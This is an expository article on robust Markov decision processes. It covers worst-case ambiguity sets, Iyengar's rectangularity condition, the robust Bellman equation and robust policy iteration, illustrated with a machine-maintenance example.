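# Robust Markov decision processes and policy improvement when the model is wrong

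## What is a robust Markov decision process, and which modelling errors does it cover?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. In a robust MDP, a set of possible environments replaces the single one, and a decision rule's score is what it earns in the worst of them. MDPs came out of operations research in the late 1940s and 1950s, where a typical problem was how much stock to order for a warehouse. They are also the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns how to act from the rewards it receives. In both fields, people tend to compute the decision rule in a model and then use it in the world, which the model rarely matches exactly.

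### The ordinary problem

The simplest kind of MDP has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. At each step the decision-maker, or agent, sees the current state and picks an action. The agent then receives a numerical reward, and the process moves at random to a next state. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier.

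A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It can depend on the whole history and choose actions at random, but the simplest kind assigns one fixed action to each state. Policies are usually compared by their expected total reward, with each later reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once per step. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, an introduction to the field, Grand-Clément (2026) notes that 1 − γ can be read as the chance that the process stops for good after any given step, as it was in the models of the 1950s. With γ = 0.9, the process would then last ten steps on average.

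The value function of a policy π lists, for every starting state s, the expected discounted total:

V^π(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, starting in s and following π

For a policy with one fixed action π(s) per state, the value today is today's reward plus the discounted value of wherever the process lands next:

V^π(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V^π(s′)

That is one linear equation per state, so anyone who knows the probabilities can solve for the values exactly.

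A machine has two states, working and broken. While it works, its owner can run it normally, for a reward of 10 and a failure probability of 0.1, or carefully, for a reward of 7 and a failure probability of 0.05. A broken machine earns 0 forever. The discount factor γ is 0.9. If the owner always runs the machine normally, the value V of a working machine satisfies V = 10 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, so V = 10 / 0.19 = 52.63. Always running it carefully gives V = 7 + 0.9 × 0.95 × V, so V = 7 / 0.145 = 48.28, which is worse than running it normally.

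Here one can compare both policies directly. With 50 states and four actions, there are about 10³⁰ policies that fix one action per state, which is too many to list. Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard set out in a 1960 book, avoids listing them by alternating two moves. The evaluation move solves the linear equations for the current policy. The greedy move then switches each state to the action that would be best for a single step if the old policy applied afterwards.

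Suppose the owner starts with careful running, worth 48.28. Running for one step and then returning to careful running is worth 10 + 0.81 × 48.28 = 49.10, so the greedy move switches to running. Evaluating the new policy gives 52.63, which is higher than 49.10 because the switch is now permanent. One careful step followed by running forever is worth 7 + 0.855 × 52.63 = 52.00, which is less than 52.63, so the procedure stops.

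In an ordinary finite MDP, this procedure always ends at a single policy that is optimal from every starting state. No state's value falls from one round to the next, and Grand-Clément shows that each round multiplies the largest gap between a state's value and its optimum by at most γ. It is much less obvious whether any of these guarantees hold when the transition probabilities are uncertain.

### When the probabilities are wrong

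Transition probabilities usually come from recorded transitions or from a simulator. The single best estimate of them is called the nominal model. Model misspecification is a difference between the model used to compute or train a policy and the environment in which the policy acts. In *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, Mastin and Jaillet study policies computed by exact planning with estimated probabilities when the system evolves according to different, true ones. In reinforcement learning, the familiar case is the "sim-to-real gap" between a simulator and the physical world. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that a policy learned in the nominal environment may fail catastrophically after even small changes to that environment.

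In the machine example, a small error in the estimated failure probability can change which policy is better. Suppose the estimate of 0.1 for running comes from two breakdowns in twenty steps. The standard exact 95% confidence interval is then about 0.01 to 0.32. If the failure probability of careful running stays at 0.05, the ranking of the two policies reverses once the true failure probability of running exceeds 0.119. The estimate would therefore have to be accurate to within two percentage points, and twenty steps provide far too little data for that. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, criticized the common practice of ignoring such errors and computing the optimal policy as if the estimate were correct.

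### The best worst case

A robust MDP keeps the states, actions and discount factor but replaces the nominal model with an ambiguity set, which is the set of models that the designer treats as possible. Many papers call this an "uncertainty set". Iyengar follows a convention from decision analysis in which "uncertainty" refers to random quantities with known probabilities and "ambiguity" to cases where the probabilities are unknown.

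Most ambiguity sets are balls around the nominal model. The designer picks a measure of distance between probability distributions and a radius, the largest distance that the set allows. In *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, for example, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2020) measure distance as a weighted sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities and call the radius a budget. The radius can vary, and it makes sense to keep it small for a transition that appears thousands of times in the record and large for one that appears twice.

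The robust problem is then

max over policies π of ( min over models P in the ambiguity set of V(π, P) )

where V(π, P) is the expected discounted reward of policy π in model P. The inner minimum is the worst-case value of π, or its robust value. The outer maximum picks the policy for which that number is highest. It is common to describe the minimum as the move of an adversary, also called nature. The order of play matters: in Iyengar's account the agent commits to a policy, and the adversary observes it and then picks the model that hurts it most. Nobody need believe that a real opponent exists. The adversary is a way of being pessimistic in a systematic fashion.

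Suppose the machine's failure probability can be anything up to 0.3 under running (a radius of 0.2 around 0.1) and anything up to 0.10 under careful running (a radius of 0.05 around 0.05). Since a broken machine earns nothing, the worst case is always the highest failure probability allowed. Running is then worth 10 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.7) = 27.03 and careful running 7 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 36.84.

| Policy | Nominal failure probability | Nominal value | Worst failure probability | Worst-case value |
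|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 0.1 | 52.63 | 0.3 | 27.03 |
| Run carefully | 0.05 | 48.28 | 0.10 | 36.84 |

The order reverses, so careful running is the robust choice. It leaves the owner 4.35 worse off if the nominal model is right and 9.81 better off if the worst model is right. The max–min rule compares policies only by the last column, so the relative likelihood of the two models doesn't affect the choice.

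In exchange, the owner is guaranteed to earn at least 36.84 in expectation from careful running, as long as the true probabilities lie in the ambiguity set. Grand-Clément notes that when the set is built from random data and contains the true model with a probability of, say, 95%, the promised value holds with at least that probability. Robustness in this sense protects against wrong probabilities, but not against bad luck under the right ones. A carefully run machine can still break at the very first step and earn 7 in total, because 36.84 is a lower bound on the average.

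(Chen and colleagues call this same max–min problem "distributionally robust", a phrase that Huan Xu and Shie Mannor use for a different one.)

### Which errors the set can hold

Robust Markov decision processes mainly address errors in the transition probabilities. Nilim and El Ghaoui distinguish two forms of this uncertainty in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. The stationary form suits an unchanging environment that has been measured badly, because the probabilities are unknown but fixed, while the time-varying form lets them change at every step and suits an environment that drifts. Statisticians prefer the stationary form because confidence regions are much easier to build for a process that does not change, but the time-varying form is easier to solve. An adversary that can change the probabilities at every step can do at least as much harm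 as one that must keep them fixed, so a lower bound on performance computed for the time-varying form also holds for the stationary form.

Some versions also allow for errors in the rewards. *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), by Givan, Leach and Dean, puts upper and lower bounds on every transition probability and reward. Most later theory treats the rewards as known, for technical reasons and not because reward estimates are thought reliable. Chen and colleagues omit reward errors for simplicity and call the transition probabilities the primary technical challenge; Grand-Clément likewise finds uncertain rewards somewhat easier. With the policy and transition probabilities fixed, the expected total is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each weight is the discounted time spent on that state and action. Changing a reward does not change the weights. In the machine example,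 running has a weight of 1 / 0.19 = 5.26, so each unit off its reward lowers the value by 5.26. Transition errors do change the weights, so their effect is not proportional to their size. Raising the failure probability of running from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers its value by 16.9, and raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers it by a further 8.7. In a larger model, the transition probabilities for different states are multiplied together along each path, which can make the worst combination very hard to find.

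Other modelling errors fall outside the framework, or mostly outside it.

A robust Markov decision process only partly covers a missing state variable. Suppose a machine fails with probability 0.02 when it is fresh and 0.3 when it is worn, but the model leaves out wear. The state "working" then doesn't determine the chance of failure, so the Markov assumption is false, and no choice of failure probability for that state can fix it. A good plan might run the fresh machine and treat the worn one carefully, but a policy based only on "working" has to treat them alike, however robust it is. *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems* (Bagnell, Ng and Schneider, 2001) used worst-case models to obtain lower bounds on performance in "nearly" Markovian problems, where the next state depends on somewhat more than the model records. The lower bound remains valid if the uncertainty set contains the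 failure probability at every level of wear and the adversary may choose again at each step, but the policy still cannot make use of the missing variable.

Robustness to errors in the transition probabilities does not correct a wrong objective. Suppose the reward of 10 counts units produced and ignores that a third of them are defective. If every model in the set shares that reward, the robust policy maximizes the worst-case value of the wrong quantity, however large the set of transition probabilities is. An ambiguity set for rewards would help only if it contained the reward the owner cares about, and an owner who had thought of that reward could have specified it directly.

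The true model may also lie outside the set. If a bad batch of parts raises the failure probability of careful running to 0.2, its value is 25.00, well below the guaranteed 36.84. A larger radius would have allowed for that, but not for a fire that destroys the building, because all models in the set share one list of states and "destroyed" is not on it. Even among the listed states, the choice of distance measure can exclude some transitions. A common choice, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from candidate to nominal, is infinite when the candidate model gives positive probability to a transition that the nominal model rules out, so a ball of any radius excludes that transition. Nilim and El Ghaoui's likelihood-based sets use the divergence in the opposite direction and can admit it. A designer who has never seen a certain transition, and so estimates its probability at zero, has good reason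 to check which direction the formula uses.

### From 1973 to 2005

The study of uncertain transition probabilities is nearly as old as MDPs. Silver (1963) made them the subject of an MIT doctoral thesis, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*. The worst-case treatment goes back at least to Satia and Lave (1973), *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*. They treated the problem as a game and adapted policy iteration to two versions, one in which nature chooses transition probabilities to minimise the expected return (max–min) and one in which it chooses them to maximise it (max–max). They also studied a Bayesian version, which puts a probability distribution on the unknown transition probabilities, and used the two game solutions as lower and upper bounds on the expected return.

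Two decades later, White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, represented the modeller's knowledge as a finite set of linear inequalities on the probabilities. These inequalities can express statistical confidence limits or verbal judgements such as "failure is less likely than not". Their methods for finding a max–min policy included a form of modified policy iteration, which replaces exact policy evaluation with an approximation that takes less computation. Ho and colleagues question the convergence guarantees of both the 1973 and 1994 algorithms.

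Finding the best policy against the worst model is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time. Bagnell and colleagues describe the problem as tractable when the ambiguity set is convex, meaning that every mixture of two models in the set also belongs to it. But Grand-Clément proves that for some convex sets even computing the worst-case value of one given policy is NP-hard, so the tractable cases need some structure beyond convexity.

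Most later work builds on two papers from 2005, which came from projects that ran in parallel: the journal version of Iyengar's report, and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Iyengar objected that earlier authors never explained how to construct their sets, and that solving their robust problem took at least ten times as much computation as solving the ordinary one. Nilim and El Ghaoui argued that separate intervals for each probability represent statistical error poorly and lead to very cautious policies. When there are many possible next states, an adversary can push a whole row of probabilities to the ends of their intervals at once, a combination that the data may make very unlikely. Separate intervals do no harm when there are only two possible next states, as in the machine example. All three researchers instead built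 their sets from statistical confidence regions, and found that the robust calculation then took only modestly more computation than the ordinary one.

Iyengar credited Nilim and El Ghaoui with the computational results but objected that their 2002 technical report had not shown that their recursion yields the true worst-case optimum. Their later conference paper states this as a theorem and refers to a longer report for the proof. Iyengar's own contribution was to spell out the structure that such a proof needs, called rectangularity. Roughly, the adversary's choice at one point must not restrict its choices at another.

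## What does Iyengar's rectangularity condition make provable?

Dynamic programming solves an ordinary MDP backwards. Once the planner has a value for each of tomorrow's states, it can find the best action today by comparing actions one step ahead. Under a worst-case criterion this can fail, because the worst model for tomorrow may be incompatible with the worst model for today. Rectangularity rules out such conflicts by assumption, so most of the ordinary theory still holds.

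### Independent choices

Iyengar gives each state s and action a its own set P(s, a) of possible next-state distributions. At every step the adversary picks one member of the relevant set, and these picks, together with the agent's policy, determine the probability of every history. Rectangularity is the requirement that every combination of picks is allowed. If D_t stands for the adversary's options at step t, a policy can face any member of the full product

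D₀ × D₁ × D₂ × …

in the same way that a rectangle contains every pairing of a horizontal with a vertical coordinate. Iyengar took the idea from two economists, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, who had developed it for decision-makers who hold several priors at once. Later papers call it (s,a)-rectangularity and usually write it as a condition on the ambiguity set:

P = { p : p(· | s, a) ∈ P(s, a) for every s and every a }

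The machine example has this form because the adversary can set the failure probability of running anywhere up to 0.3, whatever it picks for careful running. In Iyengar's version the choices are also independent over time, so the adversary may pick a different distribution each time the process returns to the same state and action. The adversary also sees the agent's current action before it picks, as in the formal definitions in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

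Iyengar describes a case where rectangularity is plainly the wrong assumption. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, announces after one step whether it is green, and shows its colour after two. Suppose that between 15 and 45 of the balls are blue. A bet that pays 1 on red has an expected value of 1/3, however many are blue. But a rectangular adversary can choose a different number of blue balls at each step. With 15 at the first step, the chance that the ball is not green is 45/90 = 0.5. With 45 at the second, the chance that a ball known not to be green is red is 30/75 = 0.4. The expected value is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 instead of 1/3.

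### How the minimum splits

Split the total reward into today's reward r₀ and the discounted reward R₁ from tomorrow on. Let p be the adversary's pick today and q its plan for all later steps. The proof of Iyengar's first theorem turns on this equality:

min over (p, q) of E[ r₀ + γR₁ ] = min over p of E_p[ r₀ + γ · (min over q of E_q[R₁]) ]

The later picks have no effect on r₀. Because the set is a product, the adversary can also choose the worst continuation for every possible next state at once, whatever it picks today. If today's pick restricted the later ones, the right-hand side could combine picks that no single model allows. It would then be too low, as in the urn example, where the left-hand side is 1/3 and the right-hand side is 0.2.

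Shapiro, in *Rectangular sets of probability measures*, calls a set rectangular when the stage-by-stage worst case equals the worst case over the whole future; in general, the former is at least as bad. This definition is broader than Iyengar's product condition. The two worst cases can agree for some objectives and differ for others, so Iyengar's statement that the recursion is valid "if and only if" his condition holds is too strong if read as a claim about every problem. However, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, report a 2024 result by Grand-Clément and coauthors that rectangular structures are essentially the only ones for which the recursion works for all rewards.

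The rest of the proof concerns the agent. After the split, the agent can do no better than follow the best continuation from each next state, and some policy comes arbitrarily close to doing so everywhere. Only today's action remains to be chosen. Suppose the agent picks it at random, taking action a with probability d(a). Since each action has its own set, the adversary minimizes separately for each one, and the result is an average of the separate minima. An average never exceeds its largest term, so the agent may as well take the action with the highest minimum for certain. For a discounted problem without an end date, this gives the robust Bellman equation:

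V(s) = max over a of ( min over p in P(s, a) of Σ_s′ p(s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ] )

The agent therefore gains nothing from randomizing or from memory, since the equation involves only the current state. Iyengar proves that the agent can restrict itself to deterministic Markov policies, which choose one action for each state and step number, without lowering the best worst-case value. In the discounted problem, it can restrict itself further to stationary policies, which use the same rule at every step. When states and actions are finite, some stationary policy is optimal from every starting state.

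### The operator and its fixed point

The robust Bellman operator T maps any list of state values V to the right-hand side of the equation above, so V solves the equation exactly when TV = V.

T is monotone: raising some entries of V cannot lower any entry of TV, because the entries carry nonnegative weights and neither the minimum nor the maximum reverses an inequality. Adding a constant c to every entry of V raises every entry of TV by exactly γc, since probabilities sum to 1. Now suppose that V and W differ by at most c in every state. Then V ≤ W + c, so TV ≤ TW + γc, and the same holds with V and W exchanged. Hence

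max over s of |TV(s) − TW(s)| ≤ γ · max over s of |V(s) − W(s)|

A map with this property is a γ-contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly leads there from any starting list.

None of this needs rectangularity. Grand-Clément proves that the operator is a monotone contraction for any compact ambiguity set (closed and bounded, in this setting), so a fixed point exists even when the adversary's choices are linked, but it may be unrelated to the worst-case value. Rectangularity is needed to show that the two are equal. Let V* be the fixed point and take any policy. Since V* assumes the best action at each step, V*(s) is at least the worst case of the policy's first-step reward plus γ times V* at the next state. Repeating this n times gives n nested minima and a remainder that shrinks like γⁿ, and rectangularity lets us merge the minima into one minimum over whole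 histories. So no policy has a worst-case value above V*, and the policy that takes the maximizing action in every state attains it. This is Theorem 5 of Iyengar's 2004 report. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) cites the robust Bellman equation as Theorem 3.2 of the journal version, Iyengar (2005).

Applying T over and over is called robust value iteration. For the machine, a broken state is worth 0, so only the value V of a working machine changes:

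TV = max( 10 + 0.63V, 7 + 0.81V )

The first term is for running and the second for careful running, both at their highest failure probabilities. Starting from 0, the values are 10, 16.30, 20.27, 23.42 and so on, approaching 36.84. Running is the better action for the first three rounds. From the fourth round on, a working machine is worth enough to make careful running better. Because the update is a contraction, each round multiplies the error by at most 0.9, and here the factor is 0.81 in the later rounds.

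In practice one stops iterating before convergence. If V is within ε of V* in every state, then by Grand-Clément's bound the policy that is greedy for V is within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the optimum. This bound is 18ε when γ = 0.9 and 198ε when γ = 0.99.

An ordinary MDP is equivalent to a linear program, but the constraints in Iyengar's robust analogue are not convex, so this standard method didn't carry over. According to Ho and colleagues, Grand-Clément and Petrik found the first convex formulation in 2024, but its exponentially large coefficients make it impractical for now.

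### What Nilim and El Ghaoui had

Nilim and El Ghaoui reached the same recursion in parallel, with costs in place of rewards. They emphasize duality, meaning that the optimal value is the same whether the agent commits first, nature commits first, or they alternate. In the machine example, if nature has to commit first, it picks failure probabilities of 0.3 and 0.10, the owner responds with careful running, and the value is again 36.84.

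Iyengar complained that their 2002 report lacked a proof, and he also made several narrower criticisms. He wrote that their recursion matched his only if each set P(s, a) was convex, which excludes even a finite list of candidate distributions. The report covered finitely many states and a fixed number of steps, while his results extend to countably many states and an infinite horizon. It also didn't discuss the structure of the measures that a policy can face. Their later conference paper addresses most of these criticisms. It assumes only that the sets contain probability distributions, explicitly allows finite lists, and covers the discounted infinite-horizon problem. It still has no named condition like rectangularity, although it defines nature's options as a product over actions and time steps.

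Most of the credit for the algorithms goes to Nilim and El Ghaoui. Iyengar says he developed his independently, but that only two improvements are new. For sets that bound Σ(p − q)²/q, a quadratic approximation to relative entropy, he kept the requirement that probabilities be nonnegative, which Nilim and El Ghaoui had dropped. He also believed he was the first to treat L1 sets.

### Computing the inner minimum

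Each application of T requires one inner minimum for every state and action. Let v(s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) be the value of landing in s′, and let q be the nominal distribution. The inner minimum is the lowest expected v over all distributions in the set. The running example has three next states with q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and v = (10, 5, 0), so the nominal expectation is 6.5.

For an L1 set, which requires Σ|p − q| ≤ κ, the answer comes from moving probability mass. Taking an amount m from one state and giving it to another changes two entries by m each, so it uses up 2m of the radius. The adversary can therefore move κ/2 in total, and it does most harm by taking from the best state and giving to the worst. With κ = 0.4 it moves 0.2 from the state worth 10 to the state worth 0. The result is p = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), with an expectation of 3 + 1.5 + 0 = 4.5. If the best state runs out, the adversary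 goes on to the next best: with κ = 1.2 it takes all 0.5 from the first state and 0.1 from the second, and the expectation falls to 1. Apart from sorting the states by value, this takes a single pass. (Anyone implementing it from Iyengar's 2004 report should watch for two slips. The formula printed in the lemma drops a term and would return 6.5 here, as if there were no adversary. The threshold rule at the end of the proof compares probability mass with κ where it should use κ/2, which would give 0 instead of 1 in the case κ = 1.2.)

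Weighted L1 sets count changes to some probabilities more heavily than others, for instance because the data give more precise estimates of them. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018), in *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs*, call the state that loses probability mass the donor and the state that gains it the receiver. Moving mass from donor i to receiver j lowers the expectation by (v_i − v_j)/(w_i + w_j) per unit of radius, where v_i and v_j are the states' values and w_i and w_j are their weights. The lowest-value state may therefore not be the best first receiver, because moving mass to it can use too much of the radius. A state can also receive mass at a small radius and donate it at a larger one. Their algorithm starts at radius zero and tracks the worst distribution as the radius grows. On small problems it ran more than 1,000 times faster than a leading commercial solver.

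For a relative-entropy set the constraint is KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s′) log( p(s′)/q(s′) ) ≤ t. Attaching a multiplier λ to it and setting the derivative to zero gives the form of the worst distribution:

p(s′) is proportional to q(s′) · exp( −v(s′)/λ )

The adversary tilts the whole distribution towards bad states, and more steeply the smaller λ is. Substituting this back leaves a problem in λ alone, however many states there are:

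worst-case expectation = max over λ ≥ 0 of ( −λt − λ log Σ_s′ q(s′) exp( −v(s′)/λ ) )

The function in brackets is concave, so bisection on its slope finds the best λ, and each trial takes one pass over the states. In the running example, λ = 10 gives p = (0.325, 0.322, 0.353), whose divergence from q is 0.084. At that radius, the expectation falls from 6.5 to 4.86. At a radius of log(1/0.2) = 1.61 or more, the adversary can put all the mass on the state worth 0. Nilim and El Ghaoui use the same kind of one-variable dual for their likelihood sets, which are defined by the divergence with its arguments reversed.

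In theory, for the quadratic sets in Iyengar's timing tests, a round of robust value iteration takes more work than a round of ordinary value iteration by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of states. In the tests, both methods needed about 154 rounds, but the robust version took 1.4 times as long at 400 states and 4.8 times as long at 2,000, a faster rise than the logarithm allows. Iyengar called the results preliminary and the code unoptimized, and noted that the bound might fail for larger problems.

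### When the actions in a state share a budget

An (s,a)-rectangular adversary can make every action look as bad as possible at the same time. That is often too pessimistic. If the actions in a state depend on a common unknown, or if it is unlikely that all the estimates are badly wrong at once, it makes more sense to limit the total error. In an s-rectangular set the adversary still chooses separately for each state, but its choices for the actions within that state may be linked:

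P = { p : ( p(· | s, a₁), …, p(· | s, a_A) ) ∈ P(s) for every s }

Ho and colleagues trace the idea to several authors, including Yann Le Tallec (2007) and Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013). A typical example caps the sum of the L1 distances over all actions in a state.

The minimum still splits between now and later, because choices in different states remain independent. What fails is the step that made randomizing pointless. The adversary has to fix one combination of distributions for all the actions in a state without knowing which action a random draw will select, so its minimum is no longer an average of separate minima. The robust Bellman equation now has a maximum over the probabilities d(a) with which the agent takes each action:

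V(s) = max over d of ( min over p in P(s) of Σ_a d(a) · Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ] )

We can call the action in the L1 example A and add an action B, which leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.6 and a state worth 0 with probability 0.4, so its nominal expectation is 6. The two actions share a radius of 0.4. If the agent always takes A, the adversary uses the whole radius on A and lowers its expectation to 4.5. If the agent always takes B, it gets 4. If it tosses a fair coin, each unit of radius lowers its expectation by 2.5, whichever action the adversary uses it on. The agent is then guaranteed 6.25 − 1 = 5.25, which is more than any deterministic rule guarantees. Randomized rules have practical drawbacks, though. Grand-Clément points out that one that selects medical treatments would be hard to explain.

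Unlike (s,a)-rectangular sets, s-rectangular sets also need to be convex for the theory to hold. Grand-Clément proves that when the set is compact, convex and s-rectangular, some stationary policy is optimal and the optimal value is again the same no matter who commits first. Without convexity, an agent with memory might guarantee a higher return than any stationary policy can.

Computation is also harder, because the agent's probabilities and the adversary's distributions have to be found together. Wiesemann and colleagues passed each update to a general-purpose solver, which is slow for all but small problems. Faster methods use the fact that the value is the same whether the agent or the adversary chooses first. The value of the state is therefore also the lowest level u to which the adversary can push every action at once. To test a given u, these methods compute, for each action, the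 smallest deviation from the nominal distribution that brings its expectation down to u, then add the deviations. Bisection tries a lower u if the total is within the budget and a higher one if it is not. In the example, A needs (6.5 − u)/5 and B needs (6 − u)/5, and the two add up to the budget of 0.4 at u = 5.25.

Ho and colleagues did this for L1 sets in 2018. Their 2026 paper extends it to any set that caps the sum of per-action deviations, provided those deviations satisfy mild conditions. It gives exact methods for weighted L1 and L2 distances and approximate ones for relative entropy and a related measure. They report that their methods are several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers, and often slower than solving ordinary MDPs by only a logarithmic factor. The method does not cover sets in which the error cannot be divided among the actions, such as general ellipsoids.

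### Fixed and changing adversaries

Iyengar proves that a dynamic adversary, which may change the probabilities at every visit to a state, and a static one, which may not, do equal harm to a stationary policy (Lemma 3 of the report, cited by Zouitine and colleagues as Lemma 3.3 of the journal version). The worst case for a stationary policy therefore doesn't depend on independence over time, which looks like the least realistic part of rectangularity because most designers believe that the probabilities they estimate are fixed.

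This is because the dynamic adversary faces an ordinary MDP. Once the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary moves through the same states, its actions are the distributions in the ambiguity set, and its rewards are the agent's with the sign reversed. Ordinary MDPs have stationary optimal policies, and a stationary policy for the adversary is a single fixed model. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives this argument, which also covers s-rectangular sets. Bagnell and colleagues had an earlier version for optimal policies and convex sets, but Iyengar's lemma holds for every stationary policy and doesn't require convexity.

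A designer who believes the probabilities are fixed can therefore use the dynamic recursion and lose nothing, provided that the agent's policy is stationary. The lemma removes the objection about repeated visits to the same state and action, but it doesn't help with the urn, where the error links two different states. Iyengar therefore goes too far in concluding that the problems with rectangularity disappear. The lemma also doesn't directly apply to problems with a fixed last step, where the best policy usually depends on the time left and a static adversary can be weaker than a dynamic one. For discounted costs, Nilim and El Ghaoui show that this gap shrinks geometrically as the horizon grows.

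The adversary knows the policy it faces, so it gains nothing useful from the history beyond the current state, but an agent facing a fixed but unknown model can use the history to learn which model it is in. Iyengar inferred that stationary policies are not optimal against a static adversary, and that the agent should use a "universal" policy like those Thomas Cover devised for investment portfolios. Zouitine and colleagues repeat in a footnote that the optimal policy may be non-stationary.

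For (s,a)-rectangular sets, learning a fixed but unknown model cannot raise the worst-case value. Let p* be the model made up of the distributions that attain the inner minima at V*. Replacing each minimum by its value at p* turns the robust Bellman equation into the ordinary one for p*, so V* is also the ordinary optimal value in that model, as *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games under Model Mismatches* (2026) shows. Memory does not raise the optimal value of a known MDP, so if the fixed model is p*, no policy earns more than V*, even one that learns, and the stationary robust policy already guarantees V*. Grand-Clément proves the same result for convex s-rectangular sets.

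Memory can improve performance in models other than the worst one. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the start state has two actions. The first leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad one otherwise, and the second has these probabilities reversed. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad one gives 0, and both lead back to the start. Let p be fixed but unknown, anywhere from 0 to 1, and let γ be 0.9. A stationary agent that tosses a coin at each visit to the start earns 2.37 in expectation whatever p is. An agent with memory could toss a coin only on the first visit, then always repeat that action if it led to the good state and always take the other action if it didn't. This agent also earns 2.37 in expectation when p = 0.5, but it earns 3.60 when p = 0.9 and 4.29 when p is 0 or 1. Its guarantee is no higher than the stationary agent's, but it does better for every fixed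 p except the worst case, p = 0.5.

If p could only be 0 or 1, the set would no longer be convex and the hard case p = 0.5 would be gone. The learning agent would then guarantee 4.29, compared with 2.37 for the coin-tosser. Against a dynamic adversary, the learning agent's guarantee drops to 0.45, while the coin-tosser still gets 2.37. The learning agent does worse because its choice is predictable after the first visit, so the adversary can make it fail every time.

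## When does each round of robust policy iteration improve the policy?

Each round of robust policy iteration raises the worst-case value of at least one state and lowers none, until the policy is optimal. This holds for every (s,a)-rectangular ambiguity set, as long as the algorithm computes worst-case values exactly and accounts for the adversary's response when it compares actions.

Iyengar's version follows Howard's procedure for ordinary MDPs, but puts a worst case into both moves:

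1. Compute the worst-case value V^π(s) of the current policy π for every state s.
2. In every state, give each action a the score min over p in P(s, a) of Σ_s′ p(s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′) ], and switch to the action with the highest score. If the current action ties for the highest score, keep it.
3. Stop if no action has changed. Otherwise go back to step 1 with the new policy.

Suppose the owner of the machine starts by always running it normally, which has a worst-case value of 27.03. If we use that value for the steps that follow, one step of normal running is again worth 27.03 and one step of careful running is worth 7 + 0.81 × 27.03 = 28.89, so the algorithm switches to careful running. Always running carefully has a worst-case value of 36.84. One step of normal running is now worth only 10 + 0.63 × 36.84 = 33.21, so the algorithm stops. The switch improves only the worst case,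 since careful running is worth less than normal running in the nominal model.

### Why no state gets worse

For a policy π, let T_π be the robust Bellman operator without the choice of action:

(T_π V)(s) = min over p in P(s, π(s)) of Σ_s′ p(s′) · [ r(s, π(s), s′) + γV(s′) ]

Like T, it is monotone and a γ-contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point. Iyengar proves that this fixed point is the policy's worst-case value V^π. Now let π′ be the policy that step 2 produces. Then

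T_π′ V^π = T V^π ≥ T_π V^π = V^π

The left equality holds because π′ takes the highest-scoring action in every state, and T maximizes over actions. The inequality holds because the actions T maximizes over include the one π takes. The right equality holds because V^π is the fixed point of T_π. So following π′ for one step and π afterwards is at least as good as following π throughout.

The new policy applies at every step, however, and not just once. Since T_π′ is monotone, applying it to both sides of T_π′ V^π ≥ V^π preserves the inequality, and doing so repeatedly gives a rising sequence:

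V^π ≤ T_π′ V^π ≤ T_π′² V^π ≤ T_π′³ V^π ≤ …

Since T_π′ is a contraction, the sequence converges to its fixed point V^π′. The limit of a rising sequence is at least as high as every member, so

V^π′ ≥ T V^π ≥ V^π

For the machine, the sequence is 27.03, 28.89, 30.40, 31.63 and so on, up to 36.84.

If some action in a state scores strictly higher than the current one, then both T V^π and V^π′ exceed V^π in that state. If no state has such an action, then T V^π = V^π, and π is optimal because the only fixed point of T is the optimal value V*. The algorithm therefore cannot stop improving at a suboptimal policy.

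Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets*, prove the theorem in a form that also shows how large the improvement is. They work with costs. For rewards, their inequality is

V^π′ − V^π ≥ (I − γP′)⁻¹ · (T V^π − V^π)

where P′ is the matrix of transition probabilities that the adversary chooses against π′. The inverse equals I + γP′ + γ²P′² + …, so its entries count discounted visits to each state, and the new policy collects the one-step gain at every visit. In the machine example the one-step gain is 28.89 − 27.03 = 1.86, and a carefully run machine spends 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26 discounted steps in the working state in the worst case. Their product is 9.81, which is exactly the rise from 27.03 to 36.84. In general the rise can be larger, because the adversary's best choice against the new policy need not be its best choice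 against the old values.

### Where the proof uses each condition

Rectangularity makes the fixed point of T_π equal to the policy's worst-case value. Without it, the proof only compares fixed points, which may differ from the policies' worst-case values. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) points out that the convergence guarantees of all the standard solution methods depend on a robust Bellman principle that fails for non-rectangular sets.

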